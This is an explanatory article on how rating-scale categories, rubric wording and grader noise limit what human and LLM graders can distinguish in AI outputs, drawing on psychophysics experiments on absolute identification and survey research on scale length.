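# How the number and wording of rating categories limit what graders can distinguish in AI outputs

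## What happens when a grader puts an output in a category

People often judge an AI system's outputs (answers, translations, summaries, speech clips) by putting each into one of a few ordered categories, such as 4 out of 5 or "good". The category records less detail than the grader noticed. A careful reader may give the same grade to two answers they can easily tell apart, and two graders who see the same merits in one answer may grade it differently. How well grades reflect differences in quality depends on the number of categories, their wording and the other outputs the grader has seen. Psychologists studied this problem with tones and line lengths decades before language models existed, and survey researchers and teachers encountered it in questionnaires and essay marks.

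### Grading chatbot answers for helpfulness

Graders usually work from a rubric, which sets out criteria and describes performance at each level. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from education research. Graders give one overall grade with a holistic rubric and a separate grade for each criterion with an analytic rubric.

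The chipmaker NVIDIA published a rubric of the second kind along with the grades people gave using it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, engaged about 1,000 people to grade chatbot answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. Helpfulness therefore has five categories, each labelled only with a number that a level description explains. A 4 requires an answer "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for"; a 3 is mostly helpful with some room for improvement; a 2 helps partially but misses the user's overall goal. The coherence labels also contain words, such as "Mostly Coherent and Clear" for a 3.

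The guidelines also include reference examples, which are sample answers with their grades. In one, the prompt quotes a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answers "No" and "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" both earn a 4 for correctness, but for helpfulness the first earns a 4 and the second a 3, presumably because the user asked for a yes or a no. A grader who had only the level descriptions could reasonably give both answers a 4 for helpfulness, so the example moves the boundary between a 3 and a 4.

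A medical team may use such grades to rank chatbots by the mean grade of their answers to patients' questions. Wang and colleagues used theirs to train a reward model, which predicts the grade an answer would get. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the categories hide a difference between answers from the reward model, its scores won't reward the chatbot for learning that difference. Researchers also use human grades to check LLM graders, which are large language models prompted to assign grades. For *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of digital work done for users, two people and an LLM grader scored the same 72 rubric components. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.628 between the LLM and the people and was 0.642 between the two people.

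Absolute grading means grading one output at a time. In a comparison, the grader sees two or more outputs and judges which is better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, gave graders six options, from "much better" through "slightly better" in each direction. As *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, a comparison can show that A is better than B without showing that both are bad. An absolute scale can record that both are bad. Researchers often mix the two methods. The *HelpSteer2* graders graded each answer separately but saw two answers to the same prompt, one after the other, because the researchers expected this to make the grades better calibrated. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives each of two answers a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and also ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far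 better). The ranking breaks ties between the scores. If both answers score 4 and the ranking is 2, the first answer's score rises by 1.5 to 5.5 and the second's falls by 1.5 to 2.5.

### The threshold model

A simple model describes the step from output to grade. Let q be the quality of an output on the criterion in question. The grader does not perceive q exactly, but a value x that differs from it by some grading noise e:

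x = q + e

The grader also holds a set of thresholds, and gives category k when x falls between two neighbouring ones:

c(k−1) < x ≤ c(k)

The lowest category has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit, so every x lands somewhere.

Suppose the thresholds on a scale from 1 to 5 lie at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and two answers have qualities of 3.6 and 4.4. A grader with no noise gives both a 4. If the grader's readings have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the weaker answer gets a 3 in 41% of gradings and a 4 in 54%, while the stronger one gets a 4 in 54% and a 5 in 42%. A single grader who grades both will put the stronger answer higher about 63% of the time, tie them in just under a third of cases and reverse them in 4%. Over many such graders, the mean grades come out near 3.6 and 4.4. Noise helps here because it pushes some readings across a threshold,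 so the average shows a difference that a grader with no noise would miss. This works only if the graders err independently and there are enough of them.

Statisticians who fit such models to real grades add a term for the grader. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which concerns summaries graded in five categories, the logarithm of the odds of grade c + 1 against grade c equals

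θ − ρ − δ − τ(c)

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the grader, δ the difficulty of earning high grades on that criterion, and τ(c) the threshold between the two categories. Statisticians call this the many-facet Rasch model. A severe grader grades as if every threshold were higher by the same amount. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so the step from 2 to 3 may represent a much larger gain in quality than the step from 4 to 5. A plain average of grades treats the steps as equal. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, leaderboards that average this way systematically reverse the direction of some effects, and more data does not correct the error.

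A real difference between two outputs can be lost at several points in this process. A grader who skims, or who lacks the expertise to spot a false claim, has a large e, so the difference may be lost in sensing, before the grader uses the scale. The grader also has to remember the thresholds from one output to the next, and if c(3) drifts during an afternoon, the same x can get a 3 early on and a 4 later. Sorting x into categories then discards any difference between values that fall between the same two thresholds, as happened with the answers at 3.6 and 4.4.

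Category labels also lose information, because graders who interpret the words differently set different thresholds. In *Autorubric* (2026), a second round of annotation on 50 items matched the original labels well for naturalness (κ = 0.870) but much less well for response length (κ = 0.506), where the border between "just right" and "too brief" was particularly hard to judge. Clearer instructions may help. In the *HelpSteer2* project, κ for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers clarified edge cases, such as how to grade helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. However, in the same round of changes, they also removed graders who persistently disagreed with the rest and kept only the three closest grades for each answer. Both steps raise κ regardless of the wording, and the published figures do not separate their effects from that of the clearer instructions.

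Finally, the surrounding outputs can shift either x or the thresholds. An average answer may look good after five bad ones.

### Agreement, discrimination and correctness

Developers who check their graders mostly check whether the graders agree with each other. Agreement is easy to compute, but it measures less than it seems to. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, a methods article from medicine, separates agreement, the degree to which scores are identical, from how well scores tell subjects apart. This second property, discrimination, means that grades differ when outputs differ in quality. A third property, correctness, means that each output receives the grade it deserves under the rubric.

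The table shows pairs of graders who each grade the same four answers. The answers deserve a 2, a 3, a 4 and a 5, in that order.

| Pair of graders | First grader | Second grader | Identical grades | Do the grades separate the answers? | Correct grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give everything a 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 of 4 | No | 2 of 8 |
| One is a level stricter | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 of 4 | Yes | 4 of 8 |
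| Both reverse the order | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4 of 4 | Yes, backwards | 0 of 8 |

The graders who give everything a 4 agree perfectly, but their ratings don't separate better answers from worse ones. The pair with one stricter grader never agrees, but each grader ranks the answers correctly. The reversed pair could occur in practice if both graders reward length and the longer answers are worse.

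Real data contain milder versions of the first row. *Inter-rater agreement and reliability of the COSMIN Checklist*, a study of a tool for appraising medical research, found that raters often chose the same response, but κ was poor for 70 of 114 items. On one item, 83% of responses were "yes", which left little variation to distinguish the articles.

LLM graders can agree closely on a rating scale even when its categories do not function as ordered steps. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments, most of them with five ordered responses. They then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, whose thresholds, unlike the c(k) above, can come out in the wrong order. When two neighbouring thresholds are reversed, the category between them is never the most likely response at any level of hatefulness,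 so it adds little as a step on the scale. The thresholds for the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide followed no overall order. Agreement on the violence question was still high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Transmitted information and reliability

Transmitted information measures how much a grade reveals about which output the grader had in hand. Its unit is the bit. One bit separates two equally likely alternatives, two bits separate four, and each further doubling adds one more. The formula is

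I = H(grade) − H(grade | output)

where H is uncertainty, the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the possible grades. The first term shows how varied the grades are overall, and the second how much they still vary when the output stays the same. Graders who give everything a 4 have no variety to begin with, so they transmit 0 bits. If the four answers in the table are equally likely to come up, each grader in the second pair transmits 2 bits, provided the record shows who gave the grade. Without the names, a 3 could belong to the second answer or to the third, and the figure drops to 1.25 bits. The reversed graders also transmit 2 bits, since anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it; the measure is blind to correctness.

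For the two answers at 3.6 and 4.4, perfect separation would take 1 bit. One grade from the noisy grader carries about 0.28.

The number of categories limits how much information a rating can carry. With five categories, the limit is about 2.3 bits, and ratings reach it only if graders use all five equally often. If 90% of outputs land in the top category, the limit falls below 0.7 bits. Adding categories raises the limit in theory, but people can identify only about five to seven levels of a simple quality, such as the pitch of a tone, without another example to compare it with.

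Reliability is the share of variation in grades that comes from the outputs and not from graders or noise. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For graded outputs that gives

ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance between graders + remaining noise)

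Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply this version, known as absolute agreement, to people and LLM graders on several scales. Absolute agreement counts differences in severity as unwanted variance, while a second version, consistency, leaves them out. For the pair with one stricter grader, absolute agreement is 0.77 and consistency is 1. For the reversed pair, both are 1. For the graders who give everything a 4, the formula divides zero by zero. Published results sometimes show a 0 in such cases, as in *Quality appraisal of clinical practice guidelines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder*, where several of the zeros are for raters whose scores did not vary.

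Averaging over graders raises reliability because differences in their severity, along with noise, partly cancel. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* compared chatbots' answers about recovery from spinal surgery. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) ranged from 0.15 for relevance to 0.52 for overall quality with a single rater, and from 0.35 to 0.77 for the mean of three raters. Even so, differences between the models on relevance, clarity and patient safety remained provisional.

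The ICC also depends on which outputs are in the set. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, nine experts graded 60 answers from three sources, and the ICC for overall quality was 0.93. It was lower when calculated for the 20 answers from any one source. The graders and the scale were the same, but answers from the same source were more alike.

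A ceiling, where outputs of different quality all receive the top category, has the same effect, but stronger. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, two AI graders scored two of the four models near the maximum, and the ICCs for those models were −0.12 and 0.05. A ceiling probably affected the *HelpSteer2* grades for coherence too. They averaged 3.64 out of 4, and κ was only 0.43 after all the filtering, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness. But the guidelines were at first unclear about whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation, and κ alone cannot separate the effect of that wording from the effect of the ceiling.

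## How many levels people can identify without a comparison

The limit of about five to seven levels comes from absolute identification experiments, in which people see or hear one item at a time, such as a line or a tone, and name its place in a set they have learned. The task resembles absolute grading, except that the items differ in only one attribute and each has a known correct response.

### The absolute identification experiment

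Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, ran a typical version of this experiment with eight white lines on a black screen. The shortest was 2.1 cm long and each of the others was 16% longer than the one before, up to 5.9 cm. The 22 students first saw the lines in order of length, each with its number. In each trial, one line appeared slightly off centre so that students couldn't judge its length by its distance from the edge of the screen. The student pressed a key from 1 to 8, then saw the correct number for three quarters of a second. Each line appeared 25 times, in random order.

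*Interpretation of Absolute Judgments Using Information Theory* (Nizami, 2010) describes a preliminary stage that earlier experimenters often added. Each observer practised until they stopped improving. The experimenter used these results to find a spacing that made all neighbouring items equally easy to tell apart, and ran the final trials with it. For most attributes, the items were spaced by equal ratios. For example, each tone's frequency was a fixed percentage above the last.

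The experimenter then counts how often each item received each response, and calculates transmitted information as for grades, with responses in place of grades and items in place of outputs. Suppose there are four equally likely tones. A listener always identifies the lowest and the highest, but can't tell the middle two apart and guesses between them. All four responses come up equally often, so their overall uncertainty is 2 bits. For a given tone, the uncertainty is 0 at the ends and 1 bit in the middle, or 0.5 on average. The listener transmits 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. To convert bits to categories, raise 2 to that power:

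number of categories = 2^I, so 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8

The listener's four responses are worth as much as 2.8 categories used without error.

### Limits for single attributes

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments that used this measure. In one, Pollack played listeners sets of 2 to 14 tones that differed in pitch. The listeners never confused tones in sets of two or three and rarely did in sets of four, but often made mistakes with five or more. Identifying 14 tones perfectly would transmit 3.8 bits, but the listeners levelled off at about 2.5 bits, which Miller called their channel capacity for pitch.

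| Attribute | Capacity in bits | Equivalent number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of a line (lowest in the review) | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Saltiness | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Position on a line | 3.25 | 9.5 |

Miller reported a mean capacity of 2.6 bits across all the attributes, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and equated the mean with about 6.5 categories. The formula gives 6.1 categories for 2.6 bits. Converting each capacity to categories before averaging would give roughly the higher figure. Individual attributes ranged from 3 to 15 categories.

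Later tabulations show a wider spread. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) lists values from 1.5 bits for the strength of an odour to 4.5 bits for the angle of a line, or from about 3 categories to about 23. Its values for the same experiments on pitch, loudness and saltiness are slightly lower (2.3, 2.2 and 1.7 bits). Most of the values in the list are still below 3.5 bits, or about 11 categories, which is few for senses that can detect very small differences.

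Hake and Garner tested in 1951 whether the permitted responses kept observers from expressing all they knew, and found that a wider choice of responses made almost no difference. Their observers judged by eye how far along a pointer was between two scale markers. The pointer could take 5, 10, 20 or 50 different positions. In one version of the task, observers could answer with any number from 0 to 100. In the other, they could answer only with the values the pointer could actually take, so ten positions meant ten possible responses. Both versions indicated a capacity of about 3.25 bits for conveying the pointer's position.

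A scale of 101 numbers could carry 6.7 bits, about twice what any observer transmitted. In the threshold model, the extra numbers divided the line into steps smaller than the observers' noise. Someone who answered 62 might well have answered 58 if shown the same position again.

The extra numbers also did no harm, but this may not hold for other tasks. The two markers stayed in view and gave 0 and 100 a fixed meaning, which few graders' scales have. Nizami recounts that when Eriksen and Hake varied the numbers of items and responses separately, transmitted information tended to be highest when the two were equal. *The roles of stimulus and response set size* likewise supported a model in which the number of response categories affects performance much more than the number of items does. Neither finding contradicts Hake and Garner's main result, that a finer response scale does not by itself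 produce finer judgements.

### The gap between identifying and discriminating

People who confuse two neighbouring items in a set can often easily tell them apart as a pair. In an experiment by Lacouture and Marley that Stewart and colleagues cite, people almost never confused two neighbouring items when those were the only two in the set, but did much worse on the same two when the set included other items. Pollack found something similar with pitch, where a listener might identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another, but not all ten in a combined series.

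Murphy, Schneider and Bailey (2010) tested younger and older adults on eight tones that differed in duration. The two groups performed essentially the same when comparing neighbouring tones in pairs, but differently when identifying single tones from the full set. Identification must therefore depend on something besides the ability to hear the difference between tones.

Once people can tell neighbouring items apart, spacing the items more widely barely helps people identify them. Brown, Neath and Chater used tones that were 3.7%, 5.0% or 7.6% apart in frequency, and Stewart and colleagues show that the pattern of confusions was nearly the same for all three spacings. This is difficult to explain with the simplest threshold model, x = q + e. If the noise has a standard deviation of half a category's width, an item in the middle of its category gets the right response 68% of the time. Doubling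 the spacing while the noise stays the same should raise that to 95%.

The model could still hold if the noise grows with the range of the set, as Durlach and Braida proposed in 1969, or if the noise arises later, when the observer turns an impression into one of the available responses. Stewart and colleagues prefer the second explanation because similarly low limits appear in hearing, taste, smell, touch and vision. Each sense could have a separate fault, but a single limit on judgement is a simpler explanation.

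Observers identify the smallest and largest items most accurately, and accuracy falls towards the middle of the set, partly because there are fewer ways to get an end item wrong. If the smallest line looks even smaller than it is, the response is still 1. With the noise assumed above, observers would identify an end item correctly 84% of the time, against 68% for any other item. But this simple model predicts equal accuracy for all the items between the ends, whereas real accuracy falls gradually towards the middle, and falls further in larger sets. Practice does not remove the pattern. Graders may have a similar advantage with very good and very bad outputs, but only if the top category does not already hold many outputs of different quality.

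### The pull toward the previous item

People also respond as if the current item were closer to the previous one than it is. For example, they overestimate the loudness of a soft tone that follows a loud one. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong effects of this general kind. Responses shift away from items further back, but this effect is weaker and fades as more items intervene.

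When Ward and Lockhead made the task harder by showing the lines more dimly and briefly, the pull toward the previous line became stronger. The observer's previous response did not cause this pull. They also had people guess numbers without seeing any lines, and showed them the supposedly correct number after each guess. The next guess moved toward that number rather than toward the person's own last guess.

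It is unclear how much of this applies to graders, who don't usually see a correct grade after each output. In some older experiments where nobody told the observers which response belonged to which item, judgements moved away from the previous item instead of toward it. But judgements also move toward the previous item when people estimate magnitudes with numbers of their own choosing. A grader's 3 may therefore depend partly on the output just before it, but the tone experiments don't show whether the grade moves toward or away from that output. A later section covers the effects of a whole batch of outputs.

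### The relative judgment model

Most explanations of absolute identification assume that people remember magnitudes, as thresholds, as examples of each item or as the two ends of the range. Stewart and colleagues proposed a model without such memory, in which people compare each item with the previous one and add the difference to the previous correct answer. If the last item was a 4 and this one seems three steps larger, they answer 7.

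Let X(n) be the physical size of the item on trial n. The difference the observer works from is

D(n) = A × ln(X(n) / X(n−1))

where A is a constant for the attribute. Using the ratio means that equal percentage increases count as equal steps. Traces of earlier differences then mix with the present one:

D′(n) = D(n) + α₁D(n−1) + α₂D(n−2) + …

The weights α lie between 0 and 1 and do not increase going further back. Finally, the observer divides D′(n) by the size of one step on the response scale, adds the result to the previous correct answer and picks a category. Noise enters at this last stage, and its size is fixed relative to the observer's limited capacity, so it causes more confusion when there are more responses to choose from. This noise accounts for the limit on transmitted information. Wider spacing between stimuli does not remove the limit because the noise is not in the senses.

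Mixing differences accounts for the effects of earlier items. Suppose items 5, 8 and 4 appear in that order, and α₁ is 0.1. The true difference between 8 and 4 is −4, but a trace of 0.3 from the earlier difference of +3 gets mixed in, so the observer works with −3.7. Adding this to 8 gives a response of 4.3, which is shifted from 4 toward the preceding 8. If the first item had been 2 instead of 5, the trace would have been 0.6 and the response 4.6. A smaller item two trials back therefore raises the response, which matches experimental findings that this item has a weaker effect in the opposite direction.

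Several experiments support the model. Stewart and Brown had people sort tones into two categories, low and high. People were accurate only when a comparison with the preceding tone settled the answer, as when a tone was lower than one they already knew to be low. If they could remember the boundary between the categories, they should have sorted the other tones accurately too. Stewart and Chater had people identify eight loudness levels, each of which could be played as a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed from one trial to the next, the previous sound influenced the response less, but accuracy fell. If people had been judging each sound on its own and the previous one only biased them, a weaker influence should have made them more accurate.

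### Evidence for long-term memory of magnitudes

Ward and Lockhead found evidence that people do remember magnitudes. They changed the loudness of a whole set of tones from one day to the next. Each day's responses were biased toward the numbers that had gone with those loudnesses the day before, so some memory of loudness must have lasted at least a day. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this result and suggest that the memory may be too imprecise to support identification, or that people have it but don't use it.

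Brown, Marley and Lacouture raised another objection in 2007. In data on line lengths, people were especially accurate when the present line differed as much as possible from the previous one. The relative judgment model predicts more noise in that case, because a large jump leaves many possible responses. Stewart (2007), in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, found the same rise in accuracy in three other data sets. When he fitted the original model to individual trials, it produced a rise that was too small. The fit improved when he let the observer sometimes compare the present item with the one two trials back. Stewart points out that if the observer could use any earlier item, the model would become a memory model. The two accounts would then differ only in how long memories of magnitudes are assumed to last.

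Unevenly spaced items narrow the difference further. When items are evenly spaced, the observer needs to know only how large a gap equals one step, but when they are unevenly spaced, the same gap can mean one step in one part of the range and two in another. Stewart and Matthews (2009) showed in *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure* that the model can fit such data if people have long-term knowledge of how the categories are arranged. Defenders of the model count this as relative knowledge, while critics see it as the kind of long-term memory the model was meant to do without.

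Guest and colleagues tested the comparison step directly. Sixteen students saw the same set of eight lines one at a time and judged how many steps separated each line from the one before. Even when the same line appeared twice in a row, they correctly answered 0 only 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. The researchers then worked out which identifications these judgements would have led to. Accuracy was much lower than in the ordinary task, and the advantage for the end items disappeared.

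If people are this bad at judging steps, they are unlikely to identify lines mainly that way. The test is not conclusive, though, because the relative judgment model may describe a process that people can't carry out deliberately, and because the feedback gave the size of the step, not the position of the line. People are also usually very accurate at identifying an item that repeats the previous one. The students failed to notice repeats, so the new task may have disrupted an ability they normally use.

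Hybrid models use both kinds of information. In one of them, SAMBA, people remember the two ends of the range and sometimes use the previous item in place of one end. SAMBA accounts for more of the known results than its rivals, but it fits the high accuracy on repeated items only if people make this substitution on 62.5% of trials, which Guest and colleagues consider too many. It seems most likely that people remember magnitudes imprecisely and also rely on what they have just seen.

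### Practice and absolute pitch

Some people far exceed the usual limit. Miller noted that musicians with absolute pitch can identify any of 50 or 60 pitches, which is nearly 6 bits, and said he could not explain this. Friedman (1967), in *Absolute judgment of more than 32 categories (5 bits)*, reported high capacities that did not depend on a rare talent. In the last two of four experiments with line lengths and divided lines, the median observer's capacity was equivalent to 28 and 45 categories.

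For a long time, practice seemed to make little difference. Weber, Green and Luce gave people 12,000 trials with only six sounds and paid them for good performance, but accuracy rose by 8.5%. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky shut himself in a soundproof booth for days to practise with tones and did not improve considerably.

Rouder, Morey and colleagues (2004), in *Learning in a unidimensional absolute identification task*, obtained a very different result with lines. One participant became nearly perfect with sets of 13 and 20 lines within five sessions. With 30 lines, three participants raised their average accuracy from 42% to 70%. Two of them had co-written the paper, so Dodds, Donkin and colleagues (2009), in *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification*, repeated the experiment with twelve newcomers. Over ten sessions, participants gained 0.84 bits if they got a second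 attempt after a mistake and 0.76 bits if they did not. A gain of 0.84 bits multiplies the equivalent number of categories by about 1.8. Six more people judged the distance between two dots in a dark room, with the monitor's edges covered so that no one could use them as a ruler. They still gained 0.55 bits.

The same group later tested other attributes in *Increasing Capacity* (Dodds, Donkin and colleagues, 2011). After about ten hours of practice, the best participants reached the equivalent of 17.5 categories for both line length and pitch, 12.6 for the distance between dots and 10.4 for angle. *Multidimensional Scaling Methods for Absolute Identification Data* (Dodds, Donkin and colleagues, 2010) gives these figures and reports that 22 of 58 people exceeded nine categories, the top of the range usually associated with Miller. Practice therefore raises the limit for some people but does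 not remove it. In the 2009 experiments, those who started well also improved most, and large sets of items seemed to help.

To test whether people perceive line length as a single attribute, the 2010 study had 27 people rate how similar pairs of lines looked. The ratings were consistent with one dimension, but the analysis could not rule out two, so practice could have taught people to use a second attribute.

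### Several attributes at once

People can identify hundreds of faces without a comparison, and faces differ in many ways at once. Experiments show that such differences raise capacity, but that a second attribute adds less than its full separate capacity. Observers judging the position of a dot in a square transmitted 4.6 bits. That is more than the 3.25 bits for position on a line, but less than the 6.5 bits that two such judgements would give separately. Pitch and loudness together gave 3.1 bits, although their separate capacities add up to 4.8. Adding sweetness to saltiness raised capacity only from 1.9 to 2.3 bits.

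Pollack and Ficks used sounds that differed in six ways: frequency, intensity, rate of interruption, the fraction of the time the sound was on, total duration and location. Each attribute had five values, which makes 15,625 different sounds. Listeners rated each attribute separately and transmitted 7.2 bits in all, equivalent to about 150 categories.

On average that is 1.2 bits per attribute, slightly more than is needed to tell high from low. Although the listeners judged each attribute crudely, their combined judgments identified a sound much more precisely than a rating of any single attribute could. A related experiment with eight attributes and two values for each gave 6.9 bits, or about 120 categories. Adding attributes can help even when they carry the same information. When Eriksen varied the size, brightness and hue of objects together, so that knowing one was enough to know the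 others, observers transmitted 4.1 bits, compared with an average of about 2.7 for one attribute alone.

### From tones to text

The experiments in Miller's review do not show that six or seven categories work best, even for tones, although some people take the review as a reason to give rating scales about seven points. Pollack's listeners already made frequent mistakes with five tones, so a set of six transmitted less than its maximum of 2.6 bits, and listeners approached their capacity only with larger sets. Six is the number of error-free categories that would carry as much information as that capacity, but no real set of six tones gave error-free responses. Miller remarked that psychologists had long used seven-point scales on intuition, but survey researchers have directly tested how many points a questionnaire scale should have.

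Answer quality also differs from pitch because it has no physical scale. An experimenter can space tones evenly and tell a listener which one was playing, but nobody can measure the quality of summaries in advance to space them evenly, and graders' answers can only be checked against other graders' opinions. Researchers can still calculate how much information grades give about which output a grader saw, but they can't count correct identifications. The gains from practice may not transfer to grading either, since people in those experiments saw the correct number after every mistake.

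Quality also has many dimensions. A reader can notice that an answer is accurate, too long and badly organised, so text is closer to Pollack and Ficks's sounds than to plain tones. Their listeners transmitted 7.2 bits because they gave six ratings for each sound. With a single rating from 1 to 5, they could have transmitted at most 2.3 bits. A single overall grade loses information in the same way, and two graders who perceive the same strengths and faults may still weigh them differently. Separate grades for accuracy, length and organisation can preserve more, even if each uses only a few categories. The benefit is smaller when the criteria overlap, because a second grade that nearly repeats the first adds little information about the output, although it may make the judgement more consistent.

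Level descriptions can also change the task. If a category requires that an answer contain no false statements, the grader looks for false statements and doesn't need to remember how good earlier answers rated 4 seemed. A limit on remembering magnitudes has little effect on this check. It matters more when two levels differ only in degree. In *HelpSteer2*, for example, the grader chooses between a 3 and a 4 for helpfulness by deciding whether an answer is mostly or completely helpful.

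Nizami argues that the capacities in Miller's review are really limits of memory, because feedback, practice and motivation all affect them. If so, graders should do better with reference examples in front of them. In the closest test of this, Guest and colleagues also showed the students who had identified the eight lines all eight at once, arranged in a circle around a target, and asked them to find the line that matched it. The students were more accurate than when they relied on memory, but they took considerably longer and still confused lines of similar length.

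## What adding categories gains and loses

When a rating scale has fewer categories than the levels of quality graders can tell apart, outputs of different quality share a grade. Adding categories reduces this loss, but it gives graders more thresholds to remember, and they may apply them less consistently. The loss from having too few categories can be calculated with arithmetic. The loss from having too many depends on the graders, and researchers have disagreed about its size since the 1920s.

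### The loss from coarse categories

Suppose the qualities of a set of outputs are spread evenly over a scale of k equal categories, and the grader has no noise. Take the width of one category as the unit. Values spread evenly over a width L have a variance of L²/12, so the qualities have a variance of k²/12. Outputs that share a grade still differ in quality, with a variance of 1/12, and the grades don't reflect these differences at all. They reflect only the remaining (k² − 1)/12, which is the variance between categories. As a share of the total, that is 1 − 1/k², and the correlation between quality and grade is the square root of this share:

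r = √(1 − 1/k²)

| Categories | Correlation between quality and grade | Share of variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 4% |
| 7 | 0.99 | 2% |

A third category recovers more than half of what two categories lose. Going from five to seven recovers only two percentage points.

The loss is larger when qualities cluster. If they follow a bell curve and five equal categories span three standard deviations on either side of the mean, 45% of outputs get the middle grade, and the correlation between grades and quality is 0.94 instead of 0.98. When researchers correlate two such measures, the loss in each lowers the result, so a true correlation of 0.50 comes out as 0.44. *Scale Coarseness as a Methodological Artifact* (Aguinis, Pierce and Culpepper, 2009) gives the same figure for five-point scales.

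The formula also assumes that the outputs cover the whole scale. If they all fall within the top fifth of the range, a grader with no noise gives them all a 5 on a five-category scale, so the grades don't distinguish them. With 25 equal categories, five would lie in that top fifth, and the correlation among these outputs would be back at 0.98. The other 20 categories would go unused, so it would be simpler to keep five categories and move all the thresholds into the top fifth.

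### How noise lets averages recover small differences

If two outputs have true qualities of 3.6 and 3.8 and are graded in whole numbers, graders with no noise give both a 4, and adding more graders doesn't reveal the difference. If the graders have noise with a standard deviation of 0.7, the weaker output gets a 3 in 39% of gradings and a 5 in 10%, while the stronger one gets a 3 in 30% and a 5 in 16%. As with the answers at 3.6 and 4.4, the mean grades from enough independent graders are then close to the true qualities.

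The number of graders needed per output is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where s² is the variance of a single grade and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With unrounded grades, s² is 0.7² = 0.49, and n is about 192. Rounding to whole numbers adds about 1/12 to the variance, the same 1/12 as in the coarseness formula, and n rises to about 225. Whole numbers therefore cost 17% more graders. Most of the expense comes from the noise, and a team with three graders per output could not reliably detect this difference on any scale.

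Aguinis and colleagues argue that asking more questions can't make up for a coarse scale. In their example, a person whose true level of trust in a supervisor is 4.4 has to answer 4 on every question, and so does a person at 3.7. This is correct if a person's judgment hardly varies between questions, but not if it varies randomly from one question to the next.

Extra categories help consistent graders most. Suppose two outputs have true qualities of 3.8 and 4.2, and graders' judgments vary around those values with a standard deviation of only 0.1. With unrounded grades, one grader per output would be enough to detect the difference. With whole numbers, each output gets a 4 in more than 99% of gradings, so detecting the difference would take thousands of graders.

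### Reliability with two to 101 categories

In 1954 the psychologist A. W. Bendig had 236 people rate 20 foods on scales with 2, 3, 5, 7 or 9 categories. Aguinis and colleagues quote Bendig's conclusion that reliability "was constant over the entire range of categories". *How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026) cites Bendig's article as evidence that reliability rises from two categories to seven, but the quoted conclusion contradicts this.

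Two categories probably did as well as nine, even if they lose a quarter of the variance, because reliability was measured on each person's total score over 20 foods, and a sum of 20 coarse answers is much finer than any one of them. In a simulation with 200 respondents, Yang and colleagues show that the gap between coarse and fine scales narrows as questions are added. On an 11-question test, reliability was 0.810 with three response options and 0.856 with a continuous line. On a 61-question test, the figures were 0.967 and 0.977. Aiken likewise found no systematic change in reliability in 1983, when 624 students rated teaching on ten questions with two to seven categories. When one grader gives a single overall grade, there are no other answers to combine with it, so the grade stays as coarse as its scale.

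In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, most of them students, only five questions about the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited, such as how prompt it was. Each person answered every question on eleven scales, in random order. Ten of the scales had from 2 to 11 categories, and on the eleventh people wrote a number from 0 to 100. Only the ends of the scales had labels, "very poor" and "very good". One to three weeks later, 129 of the people repeated the whole questionnaire.

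| Categories | Retest reliability | Internal consistency | Separation of high and low raters (t) | "Allowed you to express your feelings" (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 16.8 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 18.6 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 20.8 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 20.8 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 23.7 | 72.9 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 23.0 | 73.1 |
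| 101 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 23.4 | 79.3 |

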